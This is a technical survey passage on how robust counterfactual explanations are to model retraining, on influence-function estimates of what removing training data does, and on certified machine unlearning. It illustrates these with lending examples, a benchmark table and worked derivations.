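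*Counterfactual Explanations with Probabilistic Guarantees on their Robustness to Model Change* (Stępka, Stefanowski and Lango, 2024) presents BetaRCE, which tests each candidate on models that the lender has actually retrained. The user chooses what may change between models, such as the random seed, the data sample or the architecture. BetaRCE trains 32 models with such changes, counts how many approve the candidate, and calculates a lower limit on the approval rate among all such models. All 32 must approve to give 95 percent confidence that the rate is at least 90 percent. If one rejects the candidate, the lower limit drops to about 88 percent.

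BetaRCE can use the same 32 models for every applicant, and it works for any type of model. In tests on two datasets with three kinds of change, it met its 90 percent target in five of the six combinations and reached 88 percent in the other. Stępka and colleagues attribute the shortfall to the confidence level. Repeated testing may also have contributed, as it can with APΔS.

*A Probabilistic Consensus-Driven Approach for Robust Counterfactual Explanations* (Kostrzewa, Zieba and Stefanowski, 2026) trains an ensemble of 40 models on random resamples of the data to learn where models tend to agree. It fits a generative model of what typical inputs look like at each level of average approval, then searches for a nearby, typical input at a level of at least, for example, 0.9. On HELOC, with neural networks retrained on different data, 97.7 percent of its counterfactuals were valid, compared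 with 79.2 percent for BetaRCE, but they required about 75 percent more change to the input.

*Optimizing Recourse Under Predictive Multiplicity* (2026) extends this line of work to competing models of different types. It minimises the worst validity loss across these models while limiting how much the applicant has to change. *Quantifying Prediction Consistency Under Fine-Tuning Multiplicity in Tabular LLMs* (2024) applies a local stability score to language models that make predictions from tables. The score uses one fine-tuned model to identify predictions that other, equally good fine-tuned models are likely to share.

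A limit on the weights can also reflect changes in predictions if it measures distance using the curvature of the loss. *ElliCE* (2026) considers the models whose loss is nearly as low as the current one's, and approximates this set with an ellipsoid that is long in directions where the loss changes little and short in directions where it rises quickly. In the model with two equal features, suppose the loss is half the average squared error, t² averages 1, and we allow the loss to rise by 0.005. The sum of the weights must then stay between 1.9 and 2.1, but their difference can be anything. The output at (t, t) can therefore fall by at most 0.1t for positive t, while the output at (1, 0) can fall without limit. The curvature of the loss thus provides the distinction between realistic and unrealistic inputs that Hamman and colleagues wanted.

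### One benchmark for eight kinds of change

Scores from different papers are hard to compare because each paper uses its own updates and settings. On the Diabetes dataset, Stępka and colleagues found that 41 to 42 percent of ROAR's counterfactuals kept their class after retraining. When Kostrzewa and Zięba tested ROAR on the same dataset in September 2026, 93 percent of the initially valid counterfactuals remained valid.

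In their benchmark, Kostrzewa and Zięba tested every method on the same applicants and updated models. They trained five small neural networks on each of four datasets. For each network, they made 25 updated versions for each of eight kinds of change, 4,000 in total, and kept these separate from any models that the methods used to generate advice.

| Kind of change | Predictions that switched class | Average change in probability |
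|---|---|---|
| Training on a random resample of the data | 4.92% | 0.039 |
| Different width or depth | 4.69% | 0.038 |
| New random start | 4.57% | 0.036 |
| Flipping 1 to 10% of the labels | 3.69% | 0.045 |
| Different training settings | 3.10% | 0.028 |
| Adding new data | 2.18% | 0.017 |
| Removing 1 to 10% of the data | 1.87% | 0.014 |
| Random weight changes of up to 0.001 to 0.05 | 0.95% | 0.007 |

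Bounded weight changes, which several methods guard against, altered the fewest predictions. Retraining on a resample altered about five times as many.

The validity of counterfactuals dropped most for APΔS, which samples models from a box around the current weights. On the Breast Cancer dataset, 94 percent of its counterfactuals remained valid under bounded weight changes, but only 16 percent did after a change of architecture and 11 percent after a new random initialization. Its guarantee covers only models inside the box, so these results don't contradict it.

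The box was small because Kostrzewa and Zięba set its radius from incremental updates, at about 0.0075 on this dataset. With the radii of 0.62 to 0.71 from different random starts, APΔS returned nothing. A box with a radius between these values would still leave out the models retrained from scratch, so it couldn't guarantee anything about them.

APΔS did much better on the other datasets. The next table shows results averaged over all eight kinds of change. Each cell gives the share of initially valid counterfactuals that stayed valid, followed by the average change per feature, relative to that feature's typical spread.

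| Method | Breast Cancer | Diabetes | Wine Quality | HELOC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closest | 67.8%, 1.16 | 58.6%, 0.45 | 60.2%, 0.31 | 52.1%, 0.44 |
| APΔS | 58.5%, 0.69 | 83.5%, 0.28 | 95.7%, 0.24 | 94.7%, 0.36 |
| RBR | 77.1%, 1.10 | 81.7%, 0.54 | 76.5%, 0.33 | 66.8%, 0.49 |
| ROAR | 94.9%, 1.23 | 93.2%, 1.31 | 93.1%, 0.41 | 92.7%, 0.48 |
| Nearest approved example | 94.8%, 1.55 | 85.9%, 1.20 | 82.0%, 0.72 | 83.1%, 0.86 |
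| BetaRCE | 97.0%, 1.86 | 99.3%, 1.13 | 97.1%, 0.53 | 97.8%, 0.92 |
| RNCE | 98.5%, 1.57 | 97.9%, 1.34 | 98.9%, 0.86 | 99.2%, 0.95 |
| RobX, balanced | 99.9%, 1.92 | 100.0%, 1.36 | 99.9%, 0.80 | 100.0%, 0.96 |
| RobX, strict | 100.0%, 2.62 | 100.0%, 2.32 | 100.0%, 1.30 | 100.0%, 1.37 |

(RBR guards against changes in the distribution of data near the boundary. The "closest" method trades distance against the model's loss, so it doesn't always find the nearest counterfactual.)

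APΔS used radii of 0.034 to 0.050 on Wine Quality and HELOC, several times larger than on the other two datasets. The larger radii pushed its counterfactuals further from the boundary, which may explain why more of them survived on Wine Quality and HELOC.

Survival rates can leave out failures that happen before any update. Only 72.8 percent of ROAR's counterfactuals on Wine Quality were valid for the original model, so 67.8 percent of requests ended with a counterfactual that was valid both before and after the update. On Breast Cancer, APΔS ran out of time on 9.6 percent of requests.

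### A certificate that worked outside its box

RNCE is the best evidence for methods that assume a bounded change in weights. It certifies training examples against every weight change within a box, here with a radius of only 0.005. Its counterfactuals still remained valid 97.9 to 99.2 percent of the time, and at least 95 percent of the time for every combination of dataset and kind of change.

Part of this comes from using real training examples, but the certificate seems to help too. Returning the nearest approved example without a certificate gave a survival rate 4 to 17 percentage points lower, while requiring only 1 to 16 percent less change. RNCE's test rejects examples whose approval depends on the model's exact weights, and retraining would probably overturn those same approvals.

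The assumption was therefore false as a description of retraining, but it was useful for choosing between candidates. Kostrzewa and Zięba stress that the high survival rate depends on their retraining procedures. A different procedure could invalidate many of the same counterfactuals without contradicting the certificate.

### The price in distance

Applicants usually have to change more to follow advice that stays valid when the model changes. On HELOC, balanced RobX's advice stayed valid 100 percent of the time, compared with 94.7 percent for APΔS, but the average change it required was 2.6 times as large. The strict version of RobX required a change another 43 percent larger, with no measurable gain in validity.

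Distance alone isn't enough to make a counterfactual survive, though. On HELOC, the nearest approved example was almost as far away as BetaRCE's counterfactual but survived 15 percentage points less often. Black and colleagues found that differences in distance explained at most 17 percent of the variation in how often counterfactuals failed, and no more than 6 percent on five of their six datasets. Their explanation is that a neural network can have several boundaries near an applicant, so moving away from one may bring the applicant closer to another.

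A lender could avoid the extra effort by recording its advice and approving anyone who follows it, whatever the new model predicts. Dutta and colleagues object that this requires storage and could be unfair, because two nearly identical applicants might get different decisions. The storage objection seems weak for a lender that already keeps application records, but the fairness objection is harder to answer. They also point out that after a major economic change, the lender may not want old advice to remain valid.

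The benchmark doesn't cover that situation. ROAR's original tests used data from a changed population, and none of the benchmark's updates does. The benchmark is also limited to four tabular datasets with numerical features, the largest with 8,291 records, and to networks with two hidden layers of 32 units. Its bounded weight changes are in random directions, so a survival rate of 94 percent shows little about the worst update within the same bounds.

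## Estimating the effect of removing training data

In Black and colleagues' tests on HELOC, leaving one example out of the training data invalidated more than half of the closest counterfactuals. One can measure how much a model's predictions depend on a particular example by deleting it, retraining the model and comparing the predictions, but doing this for every example in a large dataset would take far too much computation. Influence functions, which Koh and Liang brought from statistics into machine learning in 2017, estimate the effect of deleting an example without retraining.

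### A single step from the old optimum

Let L(w) be the average loss over n training examples, and let g be the gradient of the loss on the example we want to leave out. At the optimum, the slope of L is zero. Leaving the example out takes its share, 1/n of its loss, away from L, so the new optimum is where the slope of L equals g/n. A short move Δw from the old optimum gives L a slope of about HΔw, where H is the Hessian. Setting the two equal gives

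Δw = (1/n) H⁻¹ g.

Multiplying Δw by the Jacobian for any input then gives the estimated change in the model's output there.

Suppose a model has one weight, which is also its prediction for every input, and its loss is half the squared error. It is trained on ten numbers with an average of 5, so the optimal weight is 5. If one of the numbers is 14, its gradient is 5 − 14 = −9. The curvature is 1, so the formula for removing that number gives a change of −9/10 = −0.9, to 4.1. The other nine numbers average 4, so retraining without the 14 would give a weight of 4. The estimate is slightly off because the formula uses the curvature from all ten examples, and the removed example supplied a tenth of it.

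The derivation assumes that the loss has a single optimum, that training reached it, and that removing the data moves the optimum only slightly. Logistic regression with weight decay meets these conditions well, but neural networks usually don't.

### Flat directions and damping

The formula divides by the curvature, so it predicts long moves along flat directions. If the curvature in some direction is 0.000001, the gradient is 0.001 and n is 1,000, the predicted move is

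0.001 × 0.001 / 0.000001 = 1.

Moving the weights that far raises the average training loss by only 0.0000005, so the data barely constrain the weights along this direction. If the curvature is exactly zero, the Hessian has no inverse and, as *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023) points out, there is no unique answer to estimate.

The usual remedy is damping, which adds a constant λ to the curvature in every direction. With λ = 0.01, the predicted move shrinks from 1 to about 0.0001. In a direction with curvature 100, the same damping shortens the move by only 0.01 percent. Most researchers also replace the Hessian with the Gauss–Newton matrix, which has no negative eigenvalues for the usual loss functions, as *Steering by Influence* (2026) explains.

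Damping is equivalent to adding a penalty of λ/2 times the squared Euclidean length of the move. It is a soft version of the bounded-parameter assumption, and it also depends on the units of the weights. Suppose the lender's income weight has a curvature of 1 and a gradient of 1, so the predicted move is 0.001. Recording income in thousands divides the gradient by 1,000 and the curvature by a million, which gives the numbers above. Without damping, the predicted change in output is the same in both versions of the model. Damping of 0.01 reduces that change by 1 percent in the first version and by a factor of 10,000 in the second.

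### What the damped estimate predicts

Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, showed that the damped estimate approximates a different model from the one that retraining would produce. This model minimises

average mismatch with the old model's predictions − (1/n) × loss on the removed example + (λ/2) × squared distance from the old weights.

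The result is called the proximal Bregman response function (PBRF). Its objective penalises both prediction distance and parameter distance, and the middle term pushes the model to do worse on the removed example. If the training loss is half the squared error, the mismatch is half the squared difference in outputs. For small parameter changes, the mismatch is ½ΔwᵀGΔw, and minimising the total gives the damped formula with G in place of H.

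To find out why the estimate differs from full retraining, Bae and colleagues got from one to the other in five steps:

- **Warm start:** continue training from the finished weights instead of the original random ones.
- **Proximity:** add the damping penalty.
- **Non-convergence:** replace the training loss with the mismatch term, so that the model doesn't change merely because it trains for longer.
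- **Linearisation:** replace the network and its loss with local approximations.
- **Solver:** calculate the inverse approximately.

The table shows how far each step moved the outputs on the training data, as an average Euclidean distance.

| Model and data | Warm start | Proximity | Non-convergence | Linearisation | Solver |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, cancer | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
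| Small network, concrete strength | 0.079 | 0.002 | 0.082 | 0.000 | 0.001 |
| Small network, clothing pictures | 2.968 | 0.385 | 0.408 | 0.000 | 0.007 |
| ResNet-20, handwritten digits | 4.433 | 4.061 | 4.940 | 0.001 | 0.002 |
| Small transformer, news text | 57.926 | 30.756 | 61.675 | 5.002 | 3.316 |

Most of the error arises because the estimate approximates something other than the effect of retraining without the removed examples. The mathematical approximations in the last two columns add little, but the linearisation error rises sharply when more examples are removed at once. Stronger damping reduces that error but widens the proximity gap.

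*Certified Data Removal from Machine Learning Models* (Guo, Goldstein and colleagues, 2019) uses a linear model to show how a warm start can matter. Each training example has a feature that no other example has. If training starts with all weights at zero, an example with a correct answer of 3 gives its feature a weight of 3, and without that example the weight stays at zero. But once the model fits the example exactly, the example's gradient is zero, so the influence formula predicts that removing it changes nothing. Further training on the remaining examples also leaves the weight at 3.

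Bae and colleagues also compared predicted and actual changes in test loss for five networks trained on handwritten digits. The predictions' correlation with full retraining ranged from −0.55 to 0.45, while their correlation with the PBRF ranged from 0.81 to 0.99. Only 20 examples were removed, one at a time, so the individual figures are rough, but the gap between the two ranges is clear. In another test, they continued training twice, once with the example and once without it, and took the difference to cancel the effect of the extra training. On four datasets, this raised the correlation from a range of 0.05 to 0.44 to a range of 0.52 to 0.92.

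An estimate of the PBRF can still be useful. For instance, it helped find mislabelled digits, a task that only requires knowing which examples pull the model away from the others. The estimate is much weaker evidence of what a lender's next model would predict after training from a new random start.

### Predicting a distribution of retrained models

Retraining on the same data gives a different model each time, so an influence estimate has no single correct answer to match. *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues, 2025) proposes predicting how removing an example changes the distribution of retrained models.

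They argue that leaving one example out is "not broken, just noisy" as a test. Suppose removing an example raises the average loss on some input by 0.001, while the loss varies between training runs with a standard deviation of 0.1. It would take about 80,000 runs with the example and 80,000 without it for the difference to be twice its standard error. An accurate estimate of the average change can therefore still correlate poorly with the changes measured from a few retrained models.

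An example can also affect the spread of predictions more than their average. In a small regression task, removing one example shifted the average prediction at a test point the most, but removing a different one made the predictions far more variable from run to run. A lender that wants consistent decisions could use estimates of the change in spread to find data that make its model less repeatable.

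Mlodozeniec and colleagues also justify influence functions without requiring a single optimum. Unrolled differentiation tracks how slightly reducing an example's weight affects every training step and, through those steps, the final model. They proved that, under certain conditions, the result converges to the influence formula plus a component along exactly flat directions. This version of the formula uses a pseudoinverse, which ignores those directions instead of dividing by zero.

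In a test on concrete strength, the two estimates reached a correlation of about 0.9 late in training, and the flat component hardly affected the predictions. But the theorem requires every nonzero eigenvalue of the Hessian to stay above a fixed positive value. This condition is hard for large networks to meet because their measured eigenvalues often fall gradually towards zero.

### Following the whole training run

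Ilyas and Engstrom (2025), in *MAGIC*, remove the randomness by fixing the starting parameters and the order of the data. They ask how this particular model would have turned out with different data. They calculate the exact derivative of a prediction with respect to each example's weight in training by working backwards through the run and adding up the contribution of every step.

They tested the method by removing a random 1 percent of the data many times and retraining. For a ResNet-9 trained on CIFAR-10, the correlation between predicted and actual losses was 0.96, compared with 0.25 for existing methods. For Gemma-2B, a language model they fine-tuned on instructions, it was 0.97, while existing methods did no better than guessing. Predictions got worse as they removed more data, up to 20 percent, because the effect is no longer linear in the examples' weights.

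This accuracy requires three to five times as much computation for each test input as training the model does, although *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (2026) aims to cover many inputs at once. The method fails if tiny changes in the data weights have erratic effects on training. Ilyas and Engstrom found that they could usually avoid this by training for a few hundred steps first and treating the result as the starting point, which fits Kwok and colleagues' finding that networks are most sensitive at the very start of training. However, the estimate then leaves out the influence of data used in those first steps.

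### Tests on language models

Retraining a large language model once for every training example is infeasible, so researchers often judge influence scores by whether the top-ranked texts look relevant. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) tested the scores more rigorously in *Under the Influence*. They trained GPT-2-type models on up to 5.6 billion tokens, removed all the sentences they could find with a particular grammatical feature or fact, and trained again. For the questions that only the model trained on all the data got right, they checked whether the influence scores pointed to the removed sentences.

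| What the sentences contained | Highest share of removed sentences among the ten most influential |
|---|---|
| "There are few …" and similar phrases | 86% |
| Words such as "anymore" that need a negative, or certain questions | up to 51% |
| "Himself", "herself" and similar words | 30% |
| Facts, in a model trained on mixed public text | 35% |
| Facts, in a model trained on Wikipedia | 26% |

A simple keyword search scored 100 percent for "himself" and "herself", but it did worse than the best influence method on most of the other tasks. The weakest influence method was the one that doesn't use curvature. KFAC, which approximates the curvature, did best on grammar.

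An estimate can be right despite a low score, because other sentences may also have helped. For example, a model could learn something about "the boy hurt himself" from "The boy hurt his knee". For facts about two things, such as Paris and France, 66 percent of the top sentences for the Wikipedia model mentioned only one of them and 19 percent mentioned both. Sindlinger and colleagues also cite retraining experiments by Dai and colleagues, who set aside the sentences that directly showed a grammatical feature. Removing the most influential of the remaining sentences lowered accuracy more than removing the same number at random.

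Influence scores can therefore identify useful evidence without predicting the size of its effect. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026) interprets them as measures of how strongly the trained model responds to giving a sentence more weight, not as predictions of how the model would change if retrained without it. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites several studies in which influence estimates for language models corresponded only weakly to the effects of reweighting or filtering the data.

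### Certified removal

Developers can use the same estimates to delete data from a trained model. Under the right to be forgotten in European data protection law, for example, an applicant might ask a lender to remove their records. Retraining without the records is the safest response but can be expensive. Machine unlearning means editing the existing model to try to get a similar result.

Guo and colleagues define success in terms of probabilities. Their certified removal requires that, for every set T of possible models,

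e^(−ε) ≤ P(edited model is in T) / P(retrained model is in T) ≤ e^ε.

With ε = 0.1, any set of models is at most about 10.5 percent more likely under one procedure than under the other. Someone who inspects the edited weights therefore learns very little about whether the deleted example was ever in the training data.

An edit can bring the weights close to the retrained ones without hiding that the removed example was in the training data. In the model where each example has its own feature, retraining without an example leaves the weight on its feature at exactly zero. If an edit reduces that weight from 3 to 0.001, anyone who can read the weights can still tell that the example was in the data, because the weight isn't zero.

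For linear classifiers, Guo and colleagues hide the error left by deleting an example. They add a term b·w to the training loss, where w is the weights and b is a random vector. To delete an example, they update the weights with a step like the influence estimate, using the Hessian of the loss on the remaining data. The new weights aren't quite optimal, so the loss still has a small gradient u. But retraining without the example would give exactly these weights if the random vector had been b − u. If b varies much more than u, an observer can't tell whether the weights came from deletion or retraining.

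For logistic regression with inputs of length at most 1, the leftover slope is at most

1 / (λ²(n − 1)),

where λ is now the strength of weight decay. With 100,001 examples, this is 0.1 for λ = 0.01 and 10 for λ = 0.001, so weaker weight decay requires much more noise. Weight decay keeps the curvature away from zero, as damping does, but it is part of the training objective, so a retrained model has it too and no proximity gap arises. The limit on the leftover slope grows in proportion to the number of deletions, which means that a lender with many requests would eventually have to retrain or accept a weaker guarantee.

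*Certified Data Removal Under High-dimensional Settings* (2025) adapts the definition to models with many features. It allows the guarantee to fail for some datasets, as long as such datasets are unlikely.

### Closeness to a retrained model

*Unrolling SGD* (Thudi, Deza and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes definitions of unlearning that compare weights from those that compare outputs. The two kinds of definition can give different results, as they do for the model with two equal features.

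"Unrolling SGD" favours a weight-based measure, verification error, which is the Euclidean distance between the weights of the edited model and those of a model retrained without the example. Under simplifying assumptions about the randomness in training, the paper shows that a small verification error also limits several other differences between the distributions of weights. A membership inference attack instead uses a model's outputs to guess whether an example was in the training data, but it can wrongly flag an example that a retrained model never saw.

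Measuring verification error requires the retrained model, and anyone who has that model could use it instead. Even with the same starting weights and data order, retraining can also give different weights because of tiny differences in floating-point arithmetic. Thudi and colleagues therefore derive a proxy that doesn't require retraining. They also add a penalty during training that reduces the total movement of the weights, which makes later deletion more accurate.

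A month later, Thudi and other colleagues argued against weight-based definitions in *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* (2021). They showed that two datasets with no examples in common can produce practically identical weights. For example, the one-weight model that predicts an average ends up with a weight of 5 whether it is trained on 4 and 6 or on 3 and 7. The average gradient is the same at every step, so even a complete record of the weights during training wouldn't show which numbers the developer used.

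An auditor therefore can't prove from the final weights whether a model has learned from an example. Thudi and colleagues conclude that the auditor has to check the deletion procedure itself, and that the model's owner must provide evidence that they carried it out correctly.

### When deleted knowledge returns

Weight distance can still reveal something that a model's current outputs don't. *From Dormant to Deleted* (Siddiqui, Weller et al., 2025) trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and then tried to make it forget 500 unusual pictures of aeroplanes. A model retrained without those pictures classified just under half of them correctly. Several unlearning methods lowered the original model's accuracy on them to about the same level, so by this measure the deletion had worked.

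Siddiqui and colleagues then trained the edited models slightly more, using only pictures that had not been deleted. With some methods, accuracy on the deleted pictures jumped to nearly 100 percent, although the further training included none of them. The retrained model stayed at about 50 percent. The edited models had evidently kept information about the deleted pictures that no longer showed in their predictions.

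The Euclidean distance between the original and edited weights helped predict which models would recover. Methods that moved the weights further generally resisted recovery better, and the most vulnerable methods had moved them only a short way. One plausible explanation is that a short move along a stiff direction can spoil the predictions on a few pictures while leaving most of what the model learned in place, so further training can restore those predictions.

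To test the idea, Siddiqui and colleagues moved the weights further. One method added noise with a standard deviation of 0.02 to every weight and then trained on the remaining pictures. Another directly rewarded distance from the original weights. Both resisted recovery much better than earlier methods. A third method created a high barrier between the original and edited models without moving the weights as far. It was less effective, which suggests that distance predicted resistance to recovery better than barrier height did.

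The most resistant methods also had the lowest accuracy on new pictures, so some of their advantage may come from general damage to the model. The recovery mattered only for unusual pictures, because a retrained model classifies typical ones correctly anyway. But the results were similar with a larger network and other collections of pictures.

However, a large change in a model's weights does not prove that knowledge has been deleted. A developer could move the weights of a vulnerable model a long way by reordering its hidden units, without changing any prediction. Further training would then follow the same course with the units in a different order, and the deleted knowledge would return just as easily.
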